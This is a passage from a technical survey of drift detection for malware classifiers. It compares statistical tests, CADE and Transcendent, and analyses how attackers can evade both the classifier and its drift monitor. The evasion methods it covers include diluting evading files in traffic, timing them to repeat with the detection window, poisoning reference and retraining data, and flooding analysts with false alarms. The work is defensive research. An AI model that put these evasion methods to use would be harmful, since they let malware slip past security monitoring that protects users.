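Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated images, removed images of one class, or inserted adversarial images, in each case affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the data concerned. The table shows how often several methods detected a simulated change, by the number of live images:

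| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier for old against new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall, also one of the simplest, runs a KS test on each of the probabilities that the deployed model already produces, so the operator needs no second model. It can't detect a change that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to arise by accident, and said explicitly that their approach was not a defence against worst-case attacks.

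Changes were much harder to detect when they affected only a small share of the inputs. With 1,000 live images, the best method detected 84% of changes that affected all the data concerned but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of it. Attackers often supply far less than a tenth of a filter's traffic.

A newer comparison covers detectors for continuous streams. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift and inserted one change at a random point, 50 times for each kind of change. They tuned every detector on the other six datasets, then ranked the detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found. The table gives average ranks for sudden changes, where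 1 is best:

| Detector | Monitors | High values of one feature disappear | Features swap places | One class becomes rarer | One class gets a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | errors | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | errors | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | errors | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| DDM | errors | 7.3 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| ABCD(X) | inputs | 12.7 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD, which like ADWIN compare recent errors with older ones, were the most consistent. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, was always the best at detecting swapped features but ranked near the bottom for changes in the labels. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute its poor results to changes that affect only the labels, which it can't observe. That explains its results in the last column but not in the first, where only the inputs change.

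The ranking is of limited use to someone running a malware filter, because the experiment gave every detector the correct label immediately after each prediction. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also shows that how error-based detectors compare can depend on the model they monitor. It reports that researchers have not agreed on how to count repeated alarms about one change.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors that need no labels. The first was MMD, and the second clustered the files and looked for changes in how well the clusters separated. The third, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the older files and monitors how many new files fall outside it. The third generally did best, judged by the accuracy of the models retrained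 after each alarm and the resources retraining required. Kalný and colleagues compared several drift measures on six malware families and found that none was best for every pair of families.

### Scoring single files

A drift alarm for a whole window of data doesn't identify which files caused it. CADE and Transcendent, two systems designed for security data, instead measure how far each file differs from the training data.

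CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, introduced, first trains a neural network to compress each file's features into a short vector. Training moves files of the same class close together and pushes files of different classes apart, up to a set distance. CADE then finds the centre of each class and measures how far the training files typically lie from it. For a new file at distance $d_i$ from the centre of class $i$, the score is

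$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde{d}_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_i = b \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,\big|d_i^{(j)} - \tilde{d}_i\big|, \qquad A = \min_i A_i$$

Here $d_i^{(j)}$ is the distance of training file $j$ from the centre of its class, and $\tilde{d}_i$ is the median of these distances. $\mathrm{MAD}_i$ measures how much they vary, so the same deviation gives a lower score in a loosely grouped class than in a tight one. The constant $b$ only sets the scale. A file counts as drifting if its lowest score is above 3.5.

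For example, suppose training malware has a median distance of 2.0 from its centre and a MAD of 0.4, while harmless files have a median distance of 1.0 from theirs and a MAD of 0.2. A new file is 3.6 from the malware centre and 2.6 from the harmless centre. Its scores are 4 and 8, so CADE reports drift. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a file unusually close to a centre can also score highly. A file exactly on the malware centre would score 5 for that class.

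CADE is designed mainly to find new classes, such as malware families absent from the training data. In a test on a security company's files, CADE, trained on 10 families and tested on 160 unseen ones, reached an F1 score of 0.95. New versions of a known family may be harder to detect, because they may stay close to the family's old centre. CADE also learns its distances separately from the deployed classifier, so it can be poor at finding drift that affects that classifier in particular. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) discusses this weakness.

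Transcendent, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) present in *Transcending Transcend*, does use the classifier. It needs a nonconformity score $\alpha$, a number that is higher the less a file resembles a given class. For a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, this can be the distance from the boundary with its sign reversed, so that files near the boundary count as the least typical. For a new file $z$ and a class $y$ with $n_y$ calibration files, whose labels the operator knows, Transcendent computes a p-value:

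$$p_y(z) = \frac{\text{number of calibration files in class } y \text{ with } \alpha \ge \alpha_z}{n_y}$$

If $\hat{y}$ is the class that the model predicts, then

$$\text{credibility} = p_{\hat{y}}(z), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{y \ne \hat{y}} p_y(z)$$

Credibility is high if the file resembles the class the model chose, and confidence is high if it doesn't resemble any other class. Suppose the model calls a file harmless, but only 2% of the harmless calibration files and 1% of the malicious ones are at least as unusual for their class as this file would be. The credibility is 0.02 and the confidence is 0.99, so the file is unlike both classes. A model's ordinary output probabilities can hide this, because they have to add up to 1 even if no class fits.

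Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. When it classified every app, its F1 score averaged between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how they divided the training data. Setting aside apps with low credibility raised the average on the remaining apps to between 0.76 and 0.95. Setting apps aside by the model's output probabilities instead gave at most 0.53.

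Two of the three versions had an F1 score of zero on the files they had set aside. This shows that the model would have missed all the malware among those files, but it could still have classified the harmless apps correctly. The score therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the model would have misclassified every file.

The credibility cut-offs were chosen to get the best results on older data while rejecting less than 15% of files. In the test, they rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the analysts' capacity of 80, but the test data contained only about 140 apps a day. At a 15% rejection rate, a filter that scans a million files a day would send analysts 150,000.

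### Choosing which files to inspect

A team with time for only $k$ inspections can rank the files and take the $k$ most drifted ones, without using a cut-off. With CADE these are the files with the highest scores. With Transcendent the team can multiply credibility by confidence and take the lowest results, as Yang and colleagues did in their study of attacks on both detectors. Here are five files that the model has called harmless:

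| File | Credibility | Confidence | Product | Inspected if $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.59 | no |
| B | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 | yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.23 | no |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | yes |
| E | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | no |

The team inspects B, which resembles neither class, and D, which resembles malware more than harmless files. If C is malicious, it gets through. Whether the team inspects C depends partly on the other files that arrive, because another file with a low product would push C further down the list and a day with fewer files would move it up.

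Yang and colleagues set $k$ to 500 in most experiments. Inspecting 500 files would cover about 12% of the Android apps or 8% of the Windows programs in the month of data they used, and a team that can inspect 80 files a day would need more than six days to do it. Inspecting 500 files a day would cover only 0.05% of the files at the filter that receives a million a day. The team can add the inspected files to the next training set. An attacker may try to produce a malicious file that both passes the filter and ranks too low for inspection.

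### What each method can see

| Method | Change it can detect | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Shares within one feature or score | Group counts from both windows | Very little computing |
| KS test | Distribution of one feature or score | Values from both windows | One test per feature |
| MMD | Features and their combinations | Unlabelled inputs from both windows | Grows with the square of the window size |
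| Old-against-new classifier | Any difference it can learn | Unlabelled inputs, preferably 1,000 or more | Training a model for each check |
| DDM, ADWIN | The model's error rate | Prompt, correct labels | Labelling |
| Class-share estimate | The base rate, if each class looks as before | Verdicts and known error rates | Almost none |
| CADE | Single inputs far from every known class | Labelled training data | Training a network, then inspections |
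| Transcendent | Single inputs unlike the predicted class | Labelled calibration data | 11.5 to 46 processor-hours to calibrate in the published test, then inspections |

Transcend, the original version of Transcendent, retrained the classifier once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would have taken 1.9 processor-years on their data. The new version that needs the least computation trains the classifier only once, because it sets aside part of the training data for calibration.

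Without labels, no method in the table can detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs themselves stay the same. For example, if attackers replaced legitimate users of a remote-control program one for one, the filter would receive the same files as before, but the correct labels would change.

### False alarms from many tests and from harmless change

A malware filter may read thousands of features; the EMBER2024 benchmark has 2,568. Running a KS test on each of these daily at the usual 5% level would produce about 128 false alarms a day even if nothing changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% at most. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one can still reach 79%. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his tables don't support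 this conclusion because they list identical counts with and without it.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,000 live files and a large reference window, a single KS test raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.043, which rises to about 0.076 after correcting for 2,568 tests. But if malware is 1% of traffic, even a complete change in every malicious file can't move any feature's distribution by more than 0.01. Detecting a gap that size would take about 18,500 live files with a single uncorrected test and about 58,000 with a corrected one.

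With so many files, the test also detects changes that nobody cares about. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%. The population stability index for the same change is 0.0001. Both results are correct because the change is real but too small to matter.

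Larger changes can be harmless too. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, partly because people had written the digit 6 at a slightly different angle. The difference did not noticeably harm the classifier. In another dataset, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the live ones from the other. The detector also raised an alarm there, but the model did just as well.

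They suggest checking whether a change is harmful by labelling the inputs that an old-against-new classifier scores as most clearly new, then measuring the model's accuracy on those. A fairly small number of labels was enough in their experiments. The check depends on the harmful inputs being among those that look newest. If a compiler update changes a third of all harmless files, those files could fill the whole sample, as they could an analyst's list of 500 inspections.

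False alarms waste analysts' time, and they may also make the model less accurate. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) simulated data streams in which every alarm reset the model, so it had to learn again from new data. More false alarms were associated with a higher error rate in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with a lower one in only two. Resets helped when the change was severe. But on one kind of stream with a mild change, the model made more errors when the detector correctly found the change than when it found nothing.

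Oda tries to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the correct labels by training two classifiers to tell old data from new. One uses only the features, and the other also uses the correct labels. If the second does better, the relation between features and labels has changed, and the model probably needs retraining. If both do equally well, only the inputs have changed. On his synthetic streams, the method raised no false alarms in 40 runs and identified every change correctly, though by the zero-failure bound its false alarm rate could be as high as 7%. The method needs correct labels for the new data, so an operator whose labels arrive a month late would have to wait that long to learn which kind of change it was.

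## Can an attacker evade a model without setting off a drift alarm?

An attacker can often evade a model without setting off a drift alarm, even with no effort to avoid the alarm. Most drift detectors compare whole windows of traffic, and evading files are usually such a small share of each window that even very strange ones barely change its distribution.

### Dilution

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the live files are evading ones, and the rest come from the same distribution as the reference window. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of some feature in the reference window, and $G$ its distribution among the evading files. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the windows is then

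$$D = \max_z \big|(1-\varepsilon)F(z) + \varepsilon G(z) - F(z)\big| = \varepsilon\,\max_z |G(z) - F(z)| \le \varepsilon$$

If evading files are 0.1% of traffic, the distance can't exceed 0.001, whatever the files contain. With $m$ inputs in each window, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm at a distance of about $1.358\sqrt{2/m}$. (The 2 appears because both windows now contribute random variation. The last section assumed a very large reference window.) Setting this equal to 0.001 gives

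$$m = 2\left(\frac{1.358}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 3.7 \text{ million}$$

If a feature perfectly separates the evading files from all others, a filter that scans a million files a day needs almost four days of traffic in each window. If the largest gap between $F$ and $G$ is only a half, each window needs about 15 million files. Even with perfect separation, correcting for tests on 2,568 features raises the requirement from almost 4 million files to about 11.5 million.

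The population stability index is no better at detecting the evading files. If a feature has ten equally common groups and the evading files all fall into one of them, the index rises to only 0.000009, well below the lowest conventional cut-off of 0.1.

With one-day windows, the KS test's alarm level is about 0.0019. An attacker could therefore send up to 1,900 evading files a day without setting off the alarm, almost four times the 500 malicious files that the example filter already misses.

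An operator can reduce dilution by monitoring a part of the traffic where attacks are more common. If evading files made up 10% of the files from new senders, a test on new senders alone would need only about 370 files in each window. The attacker could respond by using older accounts, so this works best when the operator divides the traffic by something hard to fake.

### Attacks that limit their own drift

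An attacker can also try to keep altered files close to the originals. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) attacked a neural network trained on BODMAS, a public collection of Windows files. Their white-box attack followed the gradient towards a "harmless" verdict, penalised large changes to the features, and limited each feature's change to 0.0005 standard deviations.

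They measured drift by comparing the classifier's scores for the malware before and after the attack. The attack set off no alarm, either without the penalty (KS distance 0.0183, stability index 0.0025) or with a penalty on straight-line distance (KS distance 0.0121, stability index 0.0008).

However, a KS distance this small limits how well the attack can have worked. The distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions, so the share of malware below the decision threshold can't have risen by more than 1.2 percentage points in the version with the penalty. Another version, which penalised maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), had a KS distance of 0.0865 and did set off an alarm. It could have let through up to 8.7 percentage points more malware. When Acharya and Zhang allowed larger changes, both the success rate and the drift went up.

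So the experiment doesn't show large-scale evasion going unnoticed. But its windows contained only malware, and an operator without labels can't separate out the malware to make that comparison. In ordinary traffic, the benign inputs mixed in with the malware would probably help this attacker more than the penalty does.

### Changes that repeat with the window

The choice of windows can hide even a large change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, consider a stream that mixes two distributions, such as ordinary files and evading ones. Let $f(t)$ be the share of evading files at time $t$. With unlimited data, a detector that compares two windows misses the change exactly when the average of $f$ is the same in both windows, for every pair it compares. For two adjacent sliding windows of length $\ell$, this means

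$$f(t) = f(t + \ell)$$

The detector misses any change that repeats exactly once per window. Suppose it compares each seven-day window with the one before, and an attacker sends 7,000 evading files every Monday and none on other days. Every window then contains 7,000 evading files, so the averages always match. A more sensitive measure of distance, such as MMD, wouldn't help, because the two windows have the same distribution.

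The first week with evading files, though, has a higher average than the week before. With seven million files in each window, the KS alarm level is about 0.0007, and the evading files could produce a gap of 0.001. The attacker might therefore set off an alarm in the first week but not afterwards, and could avoid that first alarm by increasing the number of evading files gradually over several weeks.

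Other window schemes miss different patterns. A fixed reference window misses a pattern that repeats at intervals equal to the live window's length, if the pattern's average matches the reference. A growing reference window misses only changes within its initial period. After that, the mix has to stay constant at the initial average to avoid detection.

Hinder and colleagues tested this on synthetic streams of 1,000 samples, with live windows of 100 and 500 runs for each combination. They used an MMD test and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. The table shows the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for three of the streams. Every stream contained drift, so a perfect detector would always give 0:

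| Stream | Fixed reference of 100 | Growing reference, initially 100 | Two sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats throughout | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Varies for 100 samples, then stays constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Varies for 100 samples, then repeats | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results matched the theory with one exception in the full set. At least one window scheme detected the drift in each stream, which suggests combining the schemes. A combined detector misses only the patterns that all its parts miss. With unlimited data, a growing reference and a pair of sliding windows would together miss no drift, because a pattern that both missed would have to repeat throughout and stay constant after the start, which means it never changed. In practice, each added detector also brings its own false alarms.

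The same blind spot can be useful for avoiding unwanted alarms. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, one-day windows produced alarms at weekends, when people use water differently, while one-week windows mainly found the leak. A filter's operator has the same reason to choose one-week windows, since office traffic also drops at weekends, and this makes the window length easier for an attacker to guess.

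They warn that these attacks "might be numerically unstable" and leave the question for later work. The Monday attack, for example, could fail if the attacker guessed the window length wrong. If the windows were six days long instead of seven, the detector would sometimes compare a window containing a Monday with one that didn't. The gap could then reach 0.0012, above the alarm level of 0.0008 for windows of that size.

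### Evading the classifier and the detector together

Detectors that score files individually, such as CADE and Transcendent, avoid dilution because a file's score doesn't depend on its share of traffic. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade a malware classifier and either detector at the same time.

The experiments used Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, both harmless and malicious, but had no access to the defender's models. The attacker trained substitute models and computed a single change to apply to all their malware. To keep the programs working, they could only increase feature values, for example by adding code. For Windows files, they could alter 17 of the 2,381 features. For Android apps, they could add any of the 16,978 components that the classifier looks for, but each attack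 was limited to 50 to 500 of them.

An attack on a file succeeded only if the model classified the file as harmless and the detector did not rank it among the 500 most drifted files, which analysts would inspect. Yang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. Using a substitute classifier, the attacker succeeded on 77.7% of Windows malware at the smallest limit on changes and on 100% at the two largest. On Android, success rose from 72.1% with 50 added components to 98.9% with 500.

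With CADE added, making an already large change even larger could lower the combined success rate. A moderate change moves malware towards the centre of CADE's harmless class, but a larger one can give it feature values unlike anything in the training data and push it past the centre and out the other side. The rate fell more steeply when the attacker computed the change on a substitute classifier than when the attacker used a substitute for CADE's own network and aimed for the harmless centre. An attack computed on a classifier aims for a confident "harmless" classification, however unusual the file becomes.

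Adding more components didn't always help the attacker. On Android, some attacks did worse with 100 added components than with 50, but improved with 200, when the attacker could choose from the 1,000 most informative components instead of the top 200. The results depended on which features the attacker changed as well as how many.

Transcendent behaves differently from CADE because its score depends on a file's distance from a decision boundary. Suppose files lie on a line, with typical malware at −1, typical harmless files at 1, and the boundary at 0. If an attack moves a malicious file to 5, CADE ranks it as highly drifted because it is four units from the nearest centre, but Transcendent gives it the highest possible credibility and confidence because it is much farther into the harmless side than most harmless files. Large changes computed on a substitute classifier therefore worked better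 against Transcendent than those computed on a substitute for CADE's network, even when Transcendent used the CADE network's representation of the files.

Transcendent was even easier to evade when it used the classifier's own internal representation, with much higher combined success rates on the Windows data. CADE is trained to push the two classes far apart, so the attacker has to move a file a long way. The classifier isn't trained to do this, and a change that fools it has already moved the file in the representation Transcendent uses.

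These results favour the defender because inspecting 500 files from a single month's sample is a generous budget. They may also favour the attacker, since the success rate counts each file separately. All the attacker's files carry the same change, so an analyst who inspects one could write a rule that blocks the rest. The attacks also changed only feature values, not actual programs.

### Tampering with the reference data

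So far the reference data have been clean. If a detector regularly updates its reference data with recent traffic, an attacker can influence what counts as normal. Suppose he spends a month uploading harmless programs with an unusual file layout until they make up 2% of the reference window. He then replaces them one for one with malware that has the same layout and features. As in the earlier remote-control example, only the correct labels change, so comparing the inputs reveals no drift.

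*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which studies monitoring for decisions such as fraud screening, calls evasion of this kind "structurally undetectable by unsupervised methods", which don't use labels. In its test, the relation between inputs and labels changed but the features didn't, and the monitoring system detected the change in none of five time windows. This result is almost true by definition, since the features stayed the same. It is harder to determine how often attackers can match the old inputs closely enough to avoid detection, though preparing the reference data makes such matching easier.

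Slow changes can have the same effect. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes an industrial plant whose intrusion detector regularly retrains on data that a drift detector selects. An attacker who controls some of the sensors shifts their readings gradually, so that neither detector raises an alarm and the system records the false readings as normal. Comparing new readings with an old, fixed reference as well as the regularly updated one would expose much of the shift.

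The attacker can also tamper with the data used to retrain the models. Yang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds the same change to harmless programs and submits them to a file-sharing service that the defender collects from. The defender correctly labels them harmless, so the retrained classifier learns to associate the change with harmless programs. The attacker then adds it to his malware. With 4,000 of these altered apps in the training data, malware with 50 added components evaded the Android classifier 87.8% of the time, compared with 72.1% without poisoning.

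However, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE's network must also reconstruct each file from its compressed version. If many slightly different poisoned files are close to the harmless centre, their compressed versions are too similar for the network to rebuild each one, so it learns to spread them farther out. One version of the network compressed each Windows file to eight numbers. When the attacker had used a substitute with the same design, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance of his malware from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. A version that compressed each file to 128 numbers showed no such increase.

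This defence is accidental and depends on the size of the network. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which is close to a worst case.

### False alarms on purpose

An attacker may want to set off the drift alarm. If analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files, he can submit 500 harmless files with absurd feature values to fill the list and keep his malware off it. If the team can label only 80 files a day, 80 such files are enough to use up that day's capacity. The operator might then raise the alarm threshold to reduce these alarms, which would also make real attacks harder to detect.

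*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes three kinds of harm from false data. False data can set off a false alarm, which can make the model adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, it can slow the model's adaptation or pull it in the wrong direction. False inputs that look new can also use up the labelling budget, even if the experts recognise every one as fake.

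Single corrupted records may look like ordinary noise, and are more likely to hinder adaptation than to cause an alarm. A group of false records that form a consistent pattern is harder to dismiss as noise and can cause a false alarm by itself.

Their defence is a drift detector built on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. The detector tracks the reconstruction error over successive batches and reports drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the next. To protect against poisoning, the network reduces the influence of extreme records when it updates its weights. It also models noise in each input feature and can switch off features that appear corrupted.

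Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five others on 12 data streams. In one test they gave 5% to 25% of records a wrong label, and in the other they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. Their detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both tests, and the model that relied on it kept its accuracy much better. Removing either of the detector's two additions made it less robust. Reducing the influence of extreme records helped more against single corrupted records, while modelling noise helped more against false patterns.

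Their main robustness score is hard to interpret. They define it as the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the original accuracy, so lower should be better. But in their tables they count higher scores as better, and the new detector scores 0.85 on one stream where the others score 0.55 to 0.67. Their accuracy plots show the direction of the result clearly, but the scores can't all have been calculated with the formula as stated.

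The attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody designed false data to defeat this detector. The defence relies partly on the assumption that false data are usually a small share of the stream. Malware that evades the model is also a small share, so a detector that learns to discount small, odd groups of inputs may discount a real attack too.

### A hidden second model

Sethi and Kantardzic propose a defence that looks for signs that an attacker is probing the model. They start from their earlier detector, MD3, which monitors how many inputs fall where the model is uncertain. An attacker can avoid that region by querying the model, training other models on the answers, and keeping only the inputs that those models classify with confidence.

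Their alternative, Predict-Detect, splits the features between two models. One model gives the verdicts that users and attackers see, and the other stays hidden. The system raises an alarm when the two disagree unusually often. Suppose a typical harmless file has the values (1, 1) on two features and a typical malicious one has (0, 0). If the visible model uses both features, an attacker can learn by probing that he needs to send (1, 1). If it uses only the first, both (1, 0) and (1, 1) pass, and probing can't show him that the second feature matters. If he then sends (1, 0), the hidden model disagrees because it uses the second feature.

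They simulated an attacker who probed the visible model before launching an attack halfway through a stream of 20,000 inputs. The table shows the model's accuracy over the whole stream:

| Data | No updates | MD3 | Hidden model | All labels available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
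| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 never detected the attack, but the hidden model led to an alarm every time. The system needed labels for only 2.5% of the inputs to confirm the attack and retrain.

Hiding features lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. When Sethi and Kantardzic split the features in half, the weaker model was 92.1% accurate on phishing pages and 95.9% accurate on a spam dataset, compared with 96.3% and 96.2% for a model using all the features. Giving the hidden model 10% of the features left accuracy about the same but caused extra alarms on two of the four datasets, so they suggest giving it 25% to 50%.

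Half of the inputs in these main tests were malicious, so an attack was much easier to notice than it would be in ordinary traffic. But disagreement between the two models can be a better signal than a feature's overall distribution. Suppose the models normally disagree on 0.5% of files, they disagree on every evading file, and evading files make up 0.1% of traffic. The increase in disagreement then reaches three standard deviations after about 45,000 files, compared with the 3.7 million per window for the KS test. If the models normally disagree on 5% of files, it takes about 470,000. Both figures assume that the normal rate is steady to within a tenth of a percentage point, and a new compiler version could easily change it by more than that.

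Disagreement also helps analysts choose what to label. In a synthetic stream with 5% malicious inputs, Sethi and Kantardzic labelled 25 of the 500 inputs that followed an alarm. When they took up to half of these from the inputs on which the models disagreed, 48% of the labelled inputs were malicious, compared with 4% when they chose at random. The F1 score over the stream was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for random choice.

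The main weakness is that the secret protects only against an attacker who learns by probing. The attacker in the August 2026 study had a tenth of the training data, so he could see that harmless files have the value 1 on both features. He could then imitate harmless files on all the features he could change, including the ones the hidden model uses. Changing the split after each attack also gradually reveals which features matter. Sethi and Kantardzic raise this second problem, and leave open what happens if the attacker poisons the retraining data or influences which inputs get labels.

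### When a drift detector adds protection

A drift detector adds protection when getting past it makes the attacker's main task harder. CADE can add protection by penalising the large changes that work best against the classifier, and a hidden model can if the attacker has no good source of data besides their own probes. A test on all traffic adds very little against an attack that makes up 0.1% of it, although it may still catch ordinary drift. A detector that uses the classifier's own representation, or learns what is normal from files the attacker supplied, may add little even when it scores every file.

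A drift detector appears to offer protection when its operator takes the absence of an alarm as evidence that no attack is under way. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack, and the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. If the detector catches 90% of attacks, a day without an alarm lowers that chance to about 1.2%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls to 9.5%, and the operator has learned almost nothing.

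## How well do test scores predict performance against real attackers?

Malware filters often score much higher in published tests than on files that appear later. Attackers cause some of this gap, but so does the way researchers build their tests.

### Training on the future

Researchers commonly collect several years of files, shuffle them, train on most of them and test on the rest. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code. Suppose a family first appears in June 2016 and soon has 200 variants. If a random tenth of the files go into the test set, it will contain about 20 of the variants, and the filter will probably recognise them because it trained on the other 180, whereas a filter trained in January 2016 would have seen no variants from that family.

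Information from the future can also leak into a test in less obvious ways. If the harmless apps in a collection are newer than the malicious ones, a model can separate them by the Android functions they call, without learning anything about malware. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that if researchers pick the decision threshold that works best on the test data, the detector benefits from information that no operator would have before deployment.

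Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training file is older than every test file.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless files come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in the wild.

For Android they settled on 10% malware, because estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They then tested DREBIN, the linear detector that Pierazzi's group later attacked, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. The data were 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Their score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, another name for the detection rate:

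$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Test | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's developers reported scores of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware. With 90% malware, putting the data in time order seems to make little difference, but only because the test is so easy. A filter that flagged every app would score 0.95, slightly more than DREBIN. With 10% malware, the same filter would score 0.18.

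A single score for two years also hides when the errors happen. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score $f_k$ for each month $k$ and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the area under time (AUT). For $N$ months it is

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give an area under time (AUT) of 0.70. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. DREBIN and the deep-learning detector had scored about the same on a random split. Over time, DREBIN was better for the first few months and worse after that, so the better choice depends on how soon the operator can retrain.

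AUT does not depend on how many files each month contains. If the last month in the example had 50 files and the others had 1,000 each, an average weighted by the number of files would be 0.76. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, prefer a weighted average for this reason. However, it gives the most weight to the months in which people happened to collect the most files.

The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), repeated the Android tests on 259,230 apps spanning more than five years and again found that scores could fall by up to 50% once the biases were gone. It also covers detectors for Windows programs and PDF files.

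### How quickly detectors age

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, followed Android detectors for much longer, with about a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained on 2013 and 2014 and never updated the models. Their best detector on apps from the same period was a set of decision trees:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
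| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The whole decline came from missed malware, while false alarms became slightly rarer. An operator who judged the detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving. Results varied widely from year to year around these averages. A sensible operator also would not leave a detector unchanged for a decade.

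Windows detectors have aged more slowly in recent tests. In *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), a conventional classifier trained on files from September 2019 saw its F1 fall from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a similar model's F1 fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. But more than half of the files in *Trident* were malware, which makes F1 higher than it would be in ordinary traffic.

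Saul and colleagues also looked at which malware their classifier missed. New families grew from about 3% of malware in the first test month to 15% in the last, when the classifier missed 27% of the malware from new families. Its miss rate on families in the training data also rose, from 3.6% to 15.3%, so even those families had changed enough to affect detection.

Harmless inputs change too. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) tested detectors of the domain names that malware generates to contact its controllers. From 2017 to 2025, these detectors missed more and more malicious names and raised more false alarms because legitimate names had become more varied. About a third of the most popular million domains change every year.

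### Ordinary tests, later tests and attacks

Ponte and colleagues scored 30 Windows malware detectors on three accuracy-related measures. All the detectors were trained on the same files, dated 2017 or earlier. The ordinary test score is F1 on a random tenth of that collection, and the later score is F1 on files dated 2019 to 2022. The attack score measures how much altered malware a detector still catches as the alterations grow. The attackers saw only the detector's outputs and could query it at most 500 times per file.

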